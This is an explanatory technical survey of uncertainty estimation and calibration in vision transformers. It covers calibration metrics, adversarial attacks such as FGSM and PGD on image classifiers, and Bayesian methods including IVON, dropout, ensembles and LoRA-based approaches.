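# Uncertainty estimation in vision transformers under noise and adversarial inputs

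## Vision transformers, calibration, noise and adversarial inputs

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It assigns each class a positive number, and the numbers add up to one. The largest usually serves as the network's confidence in its answer. Uncertainty estimation tries to make these numbers reliable, so that a user can accept confident answers and pass doubtful ones to a person. This is harder when images contain sensor noise, blur, or changes that an attacker has computed to cause a mistake.

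Research on uncertainty in vision transformers draws on older work on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and on adversarial inputs, which are images changed slightly to fool a classifier. Both fields developed around convolutional networks, which slide small filters over neighbouring pixels and dominated image recognition until about 2020. Much of the evidence still comes from these networks and does not always apply to transformers.

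### From image to class probabilities

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the ViT with as few changes as possible to the transformer, the architecture that was already standard for text. Take their smallest model, ViT-Base, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels. With patches 16 pixels on a side, the image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and each patch, with its three colour channels, is a list of 768 numbers. A learned matrix $E$ maps every patch to a vector of length $D$ (also 768 in ViT-Base). These vectors are the tokens. The network puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, since otherwise it would have no information about where a patch came from:

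$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base. Each layer contains an attention block, in which tokens exchange information, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, which processes each token separately.

Inside an attention block, three learned projections turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how relevant the second token is to the first. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $D_h$ as the length of a query, the attention formula is

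$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

The softmax function acts on each row of the score matrix, replacing each score $s_j$ by $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$ so that the results are positive and sum to one. If a sequence has only two tokens and one of them has scaled scores of 2 and 0, its attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and its output is 0.88 times the first value vector plus 0.12 times the second. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. Larger scores would put nearly all the weight on a single token. ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel with $D_h = 64$, joins their outputs and projects the result back to dimension 768.

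Two further devices keep a deep stack trainable. Layer normalization takes a token $x$, subtracts the mean $m$ of its own entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + c}} + \beta,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the entries and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes a correction to the token. With MSA for the multi-head attention block, layer $l$ is

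$$z'_l = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{l-1})) + z_{l-1}, \qquad z_l = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_l)) + z'_l.$$

The MLP has two linear layers with a smooth nonlinearity, GELU, between them. After the last transformer layer, the network normalizes the class token, and a linear layer maps it to one score per class, the logits $u_1, \dots, u_K$. A softmax then converts the logits into class probabilities.

The architecture affects uncertainty in at least two ways. Attention is global, so a disturbance in one patch can reach every other token in the first layer, while in a convolutional network it spreads from neighbour to neighbour. A ViT also has few built-in assumptions about how images are organised and has to learn this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes,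 after pretraining on ImageNet alone, and 84.0% after pretraining on a superset of 14 million images. The ImageNet-pretrained model reached 98.1% when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. The "sub-tiny" ViT in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reached 79.9% on the same dataset. Although both are vision transformers, a method that improves the uncertainty estimates of one may do much less for the other.

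### Why a softmax output is not automatically a trustworthy confidence

The softmax guarantees only that its outputs are nonnegative and sum to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67. Doubling the logits raises it to 0.87 without changing the predicted class or the accuracy. Accuracy therefore cannot determine the scale of the logits, and ordinary training sets it badly.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, traced miscalibration to the training loss. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its probabilities further. They observed this in a 110-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images got worse. Such overfitting is probably only part of the explanation.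 Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, cite theoretical results for high-dimensional logistic regression, a simpler model, where calibration does not simply worsen as the number of parameters grows.

Many neural networks are overconfident, but some are underconfident, so overconfidence can't be assumed of any particular model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) placed ViTs among the best-calibrated image classifiers of their day and suggested that accuracy and calibration were improving together. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that this trend had since broken. On clean ImageNet images, their ViT had 81.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.038, whereas ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had 86.2% accuracy and an error of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. The way a ViT is trained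 can also make it underconfident. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), every model trained with label smoothing, which replaces the hard target "100% this class" with a softer one, was underconfident on validation data, including the large ViT.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct, for every $p$. No finite test set can check this exactly, because hardly any two predictions share the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

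$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier labels ten images. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets four right, so that bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.7 and gets two right, for an accuracy of 0.4 and a gap of 0.3. Each bin holds half the images, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

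Two other measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a prediction is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, $\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the NLL is 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.14 if the first class is right. If the third class is right, they are 2.30 and 1.34. The NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate its average, while the Brier score never exceeds 2. Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best average result by stating the true probabilities. Both also reward accuracy, so a better value does not necessarily mean better calibration.

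ECE is easier to read but can mislead more easily. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it depends on the choice of bins, is unreliable on small test sets, and considers only the top class. ECE can therefore disagree with other metrics. In the brain tumour benchmark, sharpening the large ViT's probabilities halved its ECE, from 0.062 to 0.031, yet across the models the same correction left the Brier score and NLL on the test set unchanged or slightly worse.

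### Measuring the ranking of inputs

Refusing doubtful images depends less on true probabilities than on ranking images by confidence, with the likely mistakes at the bottom. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) made this point in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, which brought selective prediction to deep networks. A selective classifier answers only if its confidence passes a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Varying the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve.

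Coverage at a fixed risk is the share of images a system can answer while keeping its error rate on those answers within a set limit. A ViT-Base that Wieczorek and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 could answer 52.8% of images at a limit of 1% and 39.2% at a limit of 0.5%. Each of these figures is one point on the risk-coverage curve, and the area under the curve (AURC, lower is better) summarises all of it. However, *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) warns that when two curves cross, each classifier is better over part of the range, which AURC does not show.

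These numbers depend on both the classifier's overall accuracy and how well it ranks its predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates the two by comparing a classifier with a perfect ordering of its predictions. If the overall accuracy is $a$, perfect ordering gives a selective accuracy of 1 up to coverage $a$ and of $a/c$ at any larger coverage $c$. The ten-image classifier is right six times. With perfect ordering, it could answer six images without error, but its actual ordering gives a 20% error rate on the first five.

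The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value below 0.5 means that bad inputs tend to have lower uncertainty than good ones. Depending on the study, a "bad" input may be misclassified, noisy, attacked, or of an unknown class, and an AUROC for one of these is weak evidence about the others.

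The ten images also show that calibration can improve while ranking stays the same. Six predictions are correct and four are wrong, which gives 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC for detecting errors is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. Replacing every confidence of 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.7 with 0.4 lowers the ECE from 0.2 to zero. The AUROC is still 0.71 because the order is unchanged, and a user who accepts the upper half still gets one answer in five wrong. Assigning all ten images a confidence of 0.6 would also give perfect calibration, but the confidences would then be useless for finding mistakes.

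Real networks behave similarly. When Wieczorek and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted constant, to their ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 4.64% to 2.80%, but coverage at 1% risk worsened slightly, from 52.8% to 51.9%. Coverage can change because, as Rabanser and Papernot note, temperature scaling can reorder a few images by confidence when there are more than two classes, which a strictly increasing function of the confidence cannot do.

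### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Confidence uses only the top probability. Predictive entropy uses all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. If the weights $\theta$ of the network are themselves uncertain, one can draw several networks from a distribution over weights and average their predictions. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts, which Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write as

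$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta).$$

The expected entropy on the right measures how uncertain each network's prediction is, on average, and represents aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the data. The mutual information $I(y;\theta)$ measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model.

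Suppose two sampled networks classify a picture that could be a cat or a dog. One assigns a probability of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, and the other assigns the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, and more than half of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. If both networks had assigned 0.5 to each class, the total would still be 0.693, but the mutual information would be zero.

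Both terms describe uncertainty according to the fitted model, which is less than their names suggest. A deterministic baseline, which has one fixed set of weights, has zero mutual information on every image, however strange. Sampling several networks can also miss errors. If two sampled networks both assign probability 0.99 to the same wrong class, the total entropy is only 0.056, which gives no sign of the mistake.

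### Noise, attacks and unknown classes

Random noise and corruption include sensor grain, motion blur, fog and compression. They are not designed to fool the network, and unless they are severe, the picture still shows the same object. The standard test for ImageNet classifiers, ImageNet-C, applies 19 types of corruption at five strengths each.

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker selects to cause an error, within a size limit $\varepsilon$. The common limit, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, allows every pixel value to move by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, no colour value moves by more than 8 of its 255 steps, and a person will hardly notice. Such a change can still do far more harm than noise of the same size. Suppose a score is a linear function of the $d$ pixel values, with weights of equal magnitude $w$. If each pixel value moves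 by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{d}$. If every pixel value moves in the harmful direction, the score shifts by $\varepsilon w d$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the attack shifts the score about 388 times as far as the noise does. Real networks are not linear, but resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

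Images of unknown classes pose another problem because none of the available labels is correct, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe. Researchers also call this semantic shift, or describe the images as out-of-distribution inputs. The classifier should decline to label such images, but a softmax over ten digits has no "none of these" output, and its top probability can never fall below 0.1.

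An input can be both noise and adversarial. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) started from images of pure Gaussian noise and added one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The classifier, which predates vision transformers, then assigned the altered images to that class 75.3% of the time on average.

### FGSM, PGD and the white-box attacker

An attacker who wants a wrong label looks for the permitted $\delta$ that makes the classification loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

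$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

If a pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ reduces the change to $\varepsilon$. Without it, ten steps of 2/255 could change a pixel by 20/255 when the limit is 8/255. Attackers often start PGD from several random points near the image and keep the result that is worst for the model.

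In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, using convolutional networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This assumes that the gradients are informative. Gradient masking makes them uninformative, so PGD can fail even when harmful inputs exist. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, describe a form of gradient masking specific to transformers, in which adversarial training causes numerical underflow in the attention blocks. For classifiers that randomly sample their weights, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction.

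A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, or builds the image on a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target. Even with white-box access, ordinary PGD does not fully test an uncertainty method, because it maximises the classification loss, which does not include the uncertainty score. An adaptive attack is a harder test because its objective includes the score.

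According to the studies that Mondal and Jagtap review, strong white-box PGD attacks reduce the accuracy of both ViTs and convolutional networks to near zero. ViTs can do far better than convolutional networks on naturally difficult photographs, with 28.1% accuracy against 6.5% for a comparable convolutional network in one test. However, some early comparisons used large, heavily pretrained ViTs and smaller competing models.

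### Three questions to keep apart

Experiments on noisy or attacked images often report a single number as evidence of "robust uncertainty". That number may measure whether the predicted label is still correct, whether the confidence is calibrated, or whether the uncertainty separates noisy or attacked images from clean ones.

In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of image encoders on medical tasks, corruption sometimes made a model's calibration much worse even though it could still tell the classes apart well. For the encoder LLaVA-Med on photographs of the retina, expected calibration error rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the loss in class discrimination and the loss in calibration had a correlation of only 0.63.

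Whether uncertainty should separate clean images from altered ones also depends on what the system is meant to detect. If a ViT classifies slightly grainy photographs as well as clean ones, it should be equally uncertain about both, and a noise-detection AUROC of 0.5 is not a fault. The same AUROC would be alarming for PGD images that the network nearly always misclassifies. When every attacked image is misclassified, the ECE on that set equals the average confidence, and error detection has no correct predictions to compare with the errors until clean images are added. The selective risk then depends on the proportion of attacked images, so an experiment in which half the images were attacked does not give the risk for a user who expects one attack in a thousand images.

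## Learning a distribution over the weights

Epistemic uncertainty shows up only when several networks can make different predictions, and Bayesian methods draw those networks from a distribution over the weights. The distribution should cover the many settings of a ViT's weights that fit the training images about equally well. It is hard to find such a distribution for millions of weights with a practical amount of computation.

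### The predictive integral

A prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)/p(\mathcal{D})$. The prediction for a new image $x$ averages over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

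No one can compute this exactly for a ViT. The constant $p(\mathcal{D})$ is itself an integral over every weight, about 86 million of them in ViT-Base, and it has no closed form because the network has nonlinear layers. Even a Gaussian approximation is too large if it includes all the correlations between weights, because its covariance matrix would have about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ distinct entries. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ and the integral with an average over a few networks drawn from $q$.

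### The variational objective

Variational inference chooses the $q$ closest to the posterior within a simple family. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q - \ln p]$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Inserting Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\bigr) = \ln p(\mathcal{D}) - \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

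Since $\ln p(\mathcal{D})$ does not depend on $q$, maximising the expression in braces brings $q$ as close as possible to the posterior. That expression is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and it contains only quantities that a computer can estimate.

The usual family is the diagonal Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and treats the weights as independent. The expected log-likelihood rewards distributions whose sampled networks classify the training images well. On its own, it would generally shrink the distribution to a single best-fitting network. The KL term opposes this. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, it equals

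$$\sum_i \left[\ln\frac{\tau}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\mu_i = 0.5$, narrowing $\sigma_i$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that weight's contribution from 1.93 to 4.23. This increase is justified only if fitting the training images requires the extra precision. The $\mu_i^2$ term is ordinary weight decay.

A simple case shows where the two terms balance. Suppose the average loss per image rises as $h_i(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2/2$ when weight $i$ moves away from its mean, so that $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss. With $n$ training images, the best variance is

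$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n h_i + 1/\tau^2}.$$

For $n = 50{,}000$, $h_i = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$, the standard deviation is 0.045. A weight that has no effect on the loss keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1.

Many implementations multiply the KL term by a factor below one. This has the same effect on $q$ as counting every training image several times. With a factor of 0.1, the standard deviation in the example falls to 0.014. The sampled networks then fit the training data better and disagree less, and at a factor of zero, no term in the objective keeps them different. Researchers often find that such "cold" posteriors predict better than the posterior given by Bayes' rule. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) takes this as a sign that the standard objective alone does not produce well-calibrated predictions.

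Treating the weights as independent can also understate their uncertainty. If two weights have a correlation of 0.99 in a Gaussian posterior, the best diagonal approximation gives each only 14% of its true standard deviation. A variational network can therefore be overconfident about weights that the data barely determine.

### Bayes by Backprop, dropout and BayesFormer

Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, optimises the ELBO with ordinary gradient descent. Each training step draws a standard normal number $\epsilon_i$ for every weight, sets $\theta_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$, runs the network, and uses the gradient to adjust $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. The method needs twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, its random draws make the gradients noisy, and it has never scaled well.

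Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters to the network. Dropout sets random entries of a layer's input to zero during training, originally to reduce overfitting. Zeroing an entry has the same effect as zeroing all the weights that multiply it, so each random choice of entries amounts to a draw from a distribution over the weights. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises the ELBO for this distribution. Training therefore needs no extra computation, and at test time the user leaves dropout on, runs the network $T$ times and averages the results. However, the drop probability is usually fixed and doesn't depend on how well the data determine each weight. Pei, Wang and Szarvas also note in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* (2021) that the method tends to be overconfident.

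Standard transformers apply dropout in places that do not match this derivation. In *BayesFormer*, Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022) derived where the masks should go if every weight matrix is random. Their model drops entries of the input and position vectors before the embedding step. Inside each attention head, it applies three independent masks, one each to the inputs of the query, key and value projections, and it removes the usual dropout on the attention weights. Another mask acts on the input to the MLP. On a test of whether English sentences are grammatical, BayesFormer scored 63.3, against 62.1 for the same language model with standard dropout. The experiments covered language classification, long sequences, translation and active learning, so the main support for using it in a ViT is the derivation.

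### Random attention

Another option is to randomize the attention weights and keep the learned matrices fixed. Pei and colleagues add random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the attention scores before the softmax. For example, a token with scores of 2 and 0 has attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the random numbers are −0.19 and 2.25, the scores become 1.81 and 2.25, and the weights become 0.39 and 0.61. Each pass uses new random numbers, so the model may give different answers for the same input.

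In their text classification experiments, this simple version lost accuracy on familiar text when its uncertainty on unfamiliar text was good. They added a second random step in which the keys attend to a small set of learned vectors. The modified model matched Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on unfamiliar text and remained accurate, but it has to be trained. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) avoid retraining. They treat the attention weights as probabilities, draw tokens at random according to them, and use the observed proportions as the new weights. A single parameter, fitted after training, controls the amount of randomness. They tested the method on weather, time series and regression, so its value for image classification is still unknown.

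### Deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points or on differently ordered data. Averaging their probabilities often gives better uncertainty estimates than methods that explore the neighbourhood of one solution, because the members can be very different functions. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the storage, training time and prediction time of one. Ensembles of fine-tuned ViTs are also less diverse, since all members usually start from the same pretrained weights.

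The Laplace approximation measures the curvature of the loss at the weights of a trained network and uses a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of that curvature. In the one-weight example, it gives the same variance as variational inference. For a deep network the two differ, because Laplace uses the curvature at a single point, while variational training averages the loss over a region and can move the means to where the loss is flatter.

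Like a full covariance matrix, a full curvature matrix for ViT-Base is too large to store, so the common version of the Laplace approximation treats only the last layer's weights as random. With ten classes, that layer has 7,690 parameters and its matrix has 59 million entries, which is small enough to store. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this works on any trained network without retraining, but it assumes a single Gaussian peak and ignores uncertainty about the features that reach the last layer. If the earlier layers map a strange image to the same features as an ordinary cat, last-layer Laplace will assign both images the same uncertainty. Applying dropout only to the last layer has the same limitation. *VOLTA* (2026) cites an accelerated form of the Laplace approximation that covers more of the network and scales to vision transformers.

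### IVON

The Improved Variational Online Newton method (IVON) returns to optimising the variational objective directly, but it updates the variances differently from Bayes by Backprop. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed it as a replacement for AdamW, the standard optimizer for transformers. Each step draws weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian and computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss there. It then estimates the curvature of each weight as

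$$\hat h = \hat g \cdot \frac{\theta - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

To see why this works, suppose the gradient near the mean is $g_0 + h(\theta - \mu)$. The deviation $\theta - \mu$ averages zero and its square averages $\sigma^2$, so the average of $\hat h$ is exactly $h$. IVON keeps running averages of the gradient and the curvature, written $\bar g$ and $h$ below, and updates

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\frac{\bar g + \delta\mu}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}},$$

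where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight decay. The constant $\lambda$ is normally the number of training images, and raising it corresponds to down-weighting the KL term. Shen and colleagues warn that too large a value collapses the distribution, while too small a value makes training unstable.

AdamW already stores a running average of squared gradients for each weight, so IVON's curvature estimate uses little or no extra memory. Training a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, took 0.38 hours with either optimizer. IVON was slower on GPT-2, a transformer language model, taking 18.5 hours instead of 15.0 at 125 million parameters and 44.7 instead of 37.5 at 355 million. Shen and colleagues attribute the extra time to the sampling step and unoptimized code.

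The main comparison used the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. SWAG, one of the competing methods, fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) visits late in training.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one network | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.52% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
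| SWAG | 92.45% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 93.57% | 0.198 | 0.014 |

IVON was more accurate than dropout and equally well calibrated. It beat SWAG on all three measures, though by only a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy. The ensemble had the best accuracy and NLL. IVON separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.889 for SWAG, 0.880 for dropout and 0.867 for SGD. When the unfamiliar images were flowers, SWAG was slightly ahead of IVON, at 0.893 to 0.890.

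Most of IVON's gain in calibration depends on sampling. With a ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, the network with the mean weights had an ECE of 0.152, worse than SGD's 0.113. Averaging the predictions of 64 sampled networks reduced it to 0.021. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the mean network had an ECE of 0.035, compared with 0.038 for SGD and 0.066 for AdamW, and sampling reduced it to 0.022.

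These image results all come from convolutional networks. The learned variances are also not always useful. In a small regression experiment in *VIKING* (2025), which proposes a rival variational method, IVON fitted the data well, but its sampled functions were uninformative about uncertainty.

### Why early Bayesian transformers failed

Before IVON, there was good reason to doubt that weight distributions suited transformers. In *The Bayesian Transformer*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, Cinquin (2021) tried several methods on a tiny ViT with two attention blocks and one head, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Ordinary training reached 97.9% accuracy. Variational inference with a diagonal Gaussian over all the weights reached 10.1%, which is chance level for ten digits, and four other families of distributions did no better. The uncertainty was also near chance at telling digits from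 pictures of clothing, with an AUROC of 0.505, against 0.898 for the ordinary network.

Simpler methods worked. The Laplace approximation reached 97.2%, and dropout with a learned drop probability reached 98.1%, with an ECE of 0.020 compared with 0.022 for ordinary training. Restricting the Gaussian to the attention layer brought variational inference back to 95.9%. Only an ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.923, beat the ordinary network at detecting the clothing.

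Cinquin suspected that the prior was at fault. He collected transformer weights from 900 ordinary training runs, found that their distributions varied with the layer and the dataset, and chose new priors to match. On MNIST, the new priors improved the log-likelihood of Gaussian variational inference by 27%, from −3.18 to about −2.32 per image. This is still slightly worse than assigning equal probability to all ten digits, which gives −2.30.

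He hypothesized more broadly that a simple distribution over a transformer's weights corresponds to a complicated and often meaningless distribution over its predictions. Query and key weights multiply each other before passing through a softmax, so independent noise in both can scramble the attention pattern. He therefore tried random attention scores with fixed weights, which leads towards Gaussian-process attention. Gaussian noise in the scores preserved accuracy (97.9%), but the AUROC for clothing was 0.862, still below the ordinary network's.

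Wieczorek and colleagues avoided this failure when they trained their two ViTs with IVON. Both networks also have a diagonal Gaussian over the weights, but they learned to classify well above chance, and the mean network of the ViT-Base reached 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100. IVON scales each update by the estimated curvature and starts from a narrow distribution, which probably keeps the noise from overwhelming training in the first steps. The two studies also differ in datasets, network sizes and training settings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the optimizer.

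Pretraining has also made the problem easier. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses publicly available pretrained weights as the mean of the prior. The KL term then pulls the weights towards values that already work, rather than towards zero, where the network would compute nothing useful.

### Small distributions for fine-tuned ViTs

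Pretraining also allows most weights to stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 1024 by 1024 projection in the large ViT, a rank-8 correction has 16,384 parameters instead of about a million. Learning a distribution over so few parameters takes much less computation.

*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the entries of $A$. The noise is proportional to each entry's size, and a small auxiliary network sets its overall scale for each input. The paper fine-tunes a large ViT on four datasets. Training took 1.29 times the computation of full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 93.62%, against 93.59% for ordinary LoRA, and ECE was 4.12%, against 4.25%. ECE fell from 0.81% to 0.71% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.62% to 0.63% on a dataset of flowers. These differences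 are small and give little reason to prefer the Bayesian version for its calibration on clean images.

Ensembles of low-rank corrections have produced larger gains. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) gave one frozen ViT 16 different sets of corrections and averaged the 16 predictions. On CIFAR-100, this method reached 82.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.035, compared with 79.8% and 0.100 for an ensemble of 16 fully fine-tuned ViTs, and 77.1% and 0.055 for Monte Carlo dropout. It needed about a fourteenth as many parameters as the fully fine-tuned ensemble and ran more than five times as fast on single images.

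The ensemble accounts for only part of the improvement. A single ViT with LoRA had an ECE of 0.014, lower than any ensemble in the comparison, while a single fully fine-tuned ViT had 0.145. Averaging 16 LoRA networks made the predictions underconfident and raised the ECE, although NLL improved from 0.671 to 0.587. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs, however, the LoRA ensemble had a lower ECE than the single LoRA network (0.037 versus 0.085) and higher accuracy (88.0% versus 83.2%). Mühlematter and colleagues split this dataset by image rather than by lesion, so some test lesions may also appear in the training set, and the accuracies may be too high for new patients.

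### The price of sampling

IVON has made training affordable, but prediction still requires an average over sampled networks:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m), \qquad \theta_m \sim q(\theta).$$

Each $\theta_m$ changes the activations from the first random layer onwards, so $M$ samples need $M$ forward passes. But last-layer methods can compute the features once and resample only the last layer. Running the passes in parallel takes less time but the same amount of computation.

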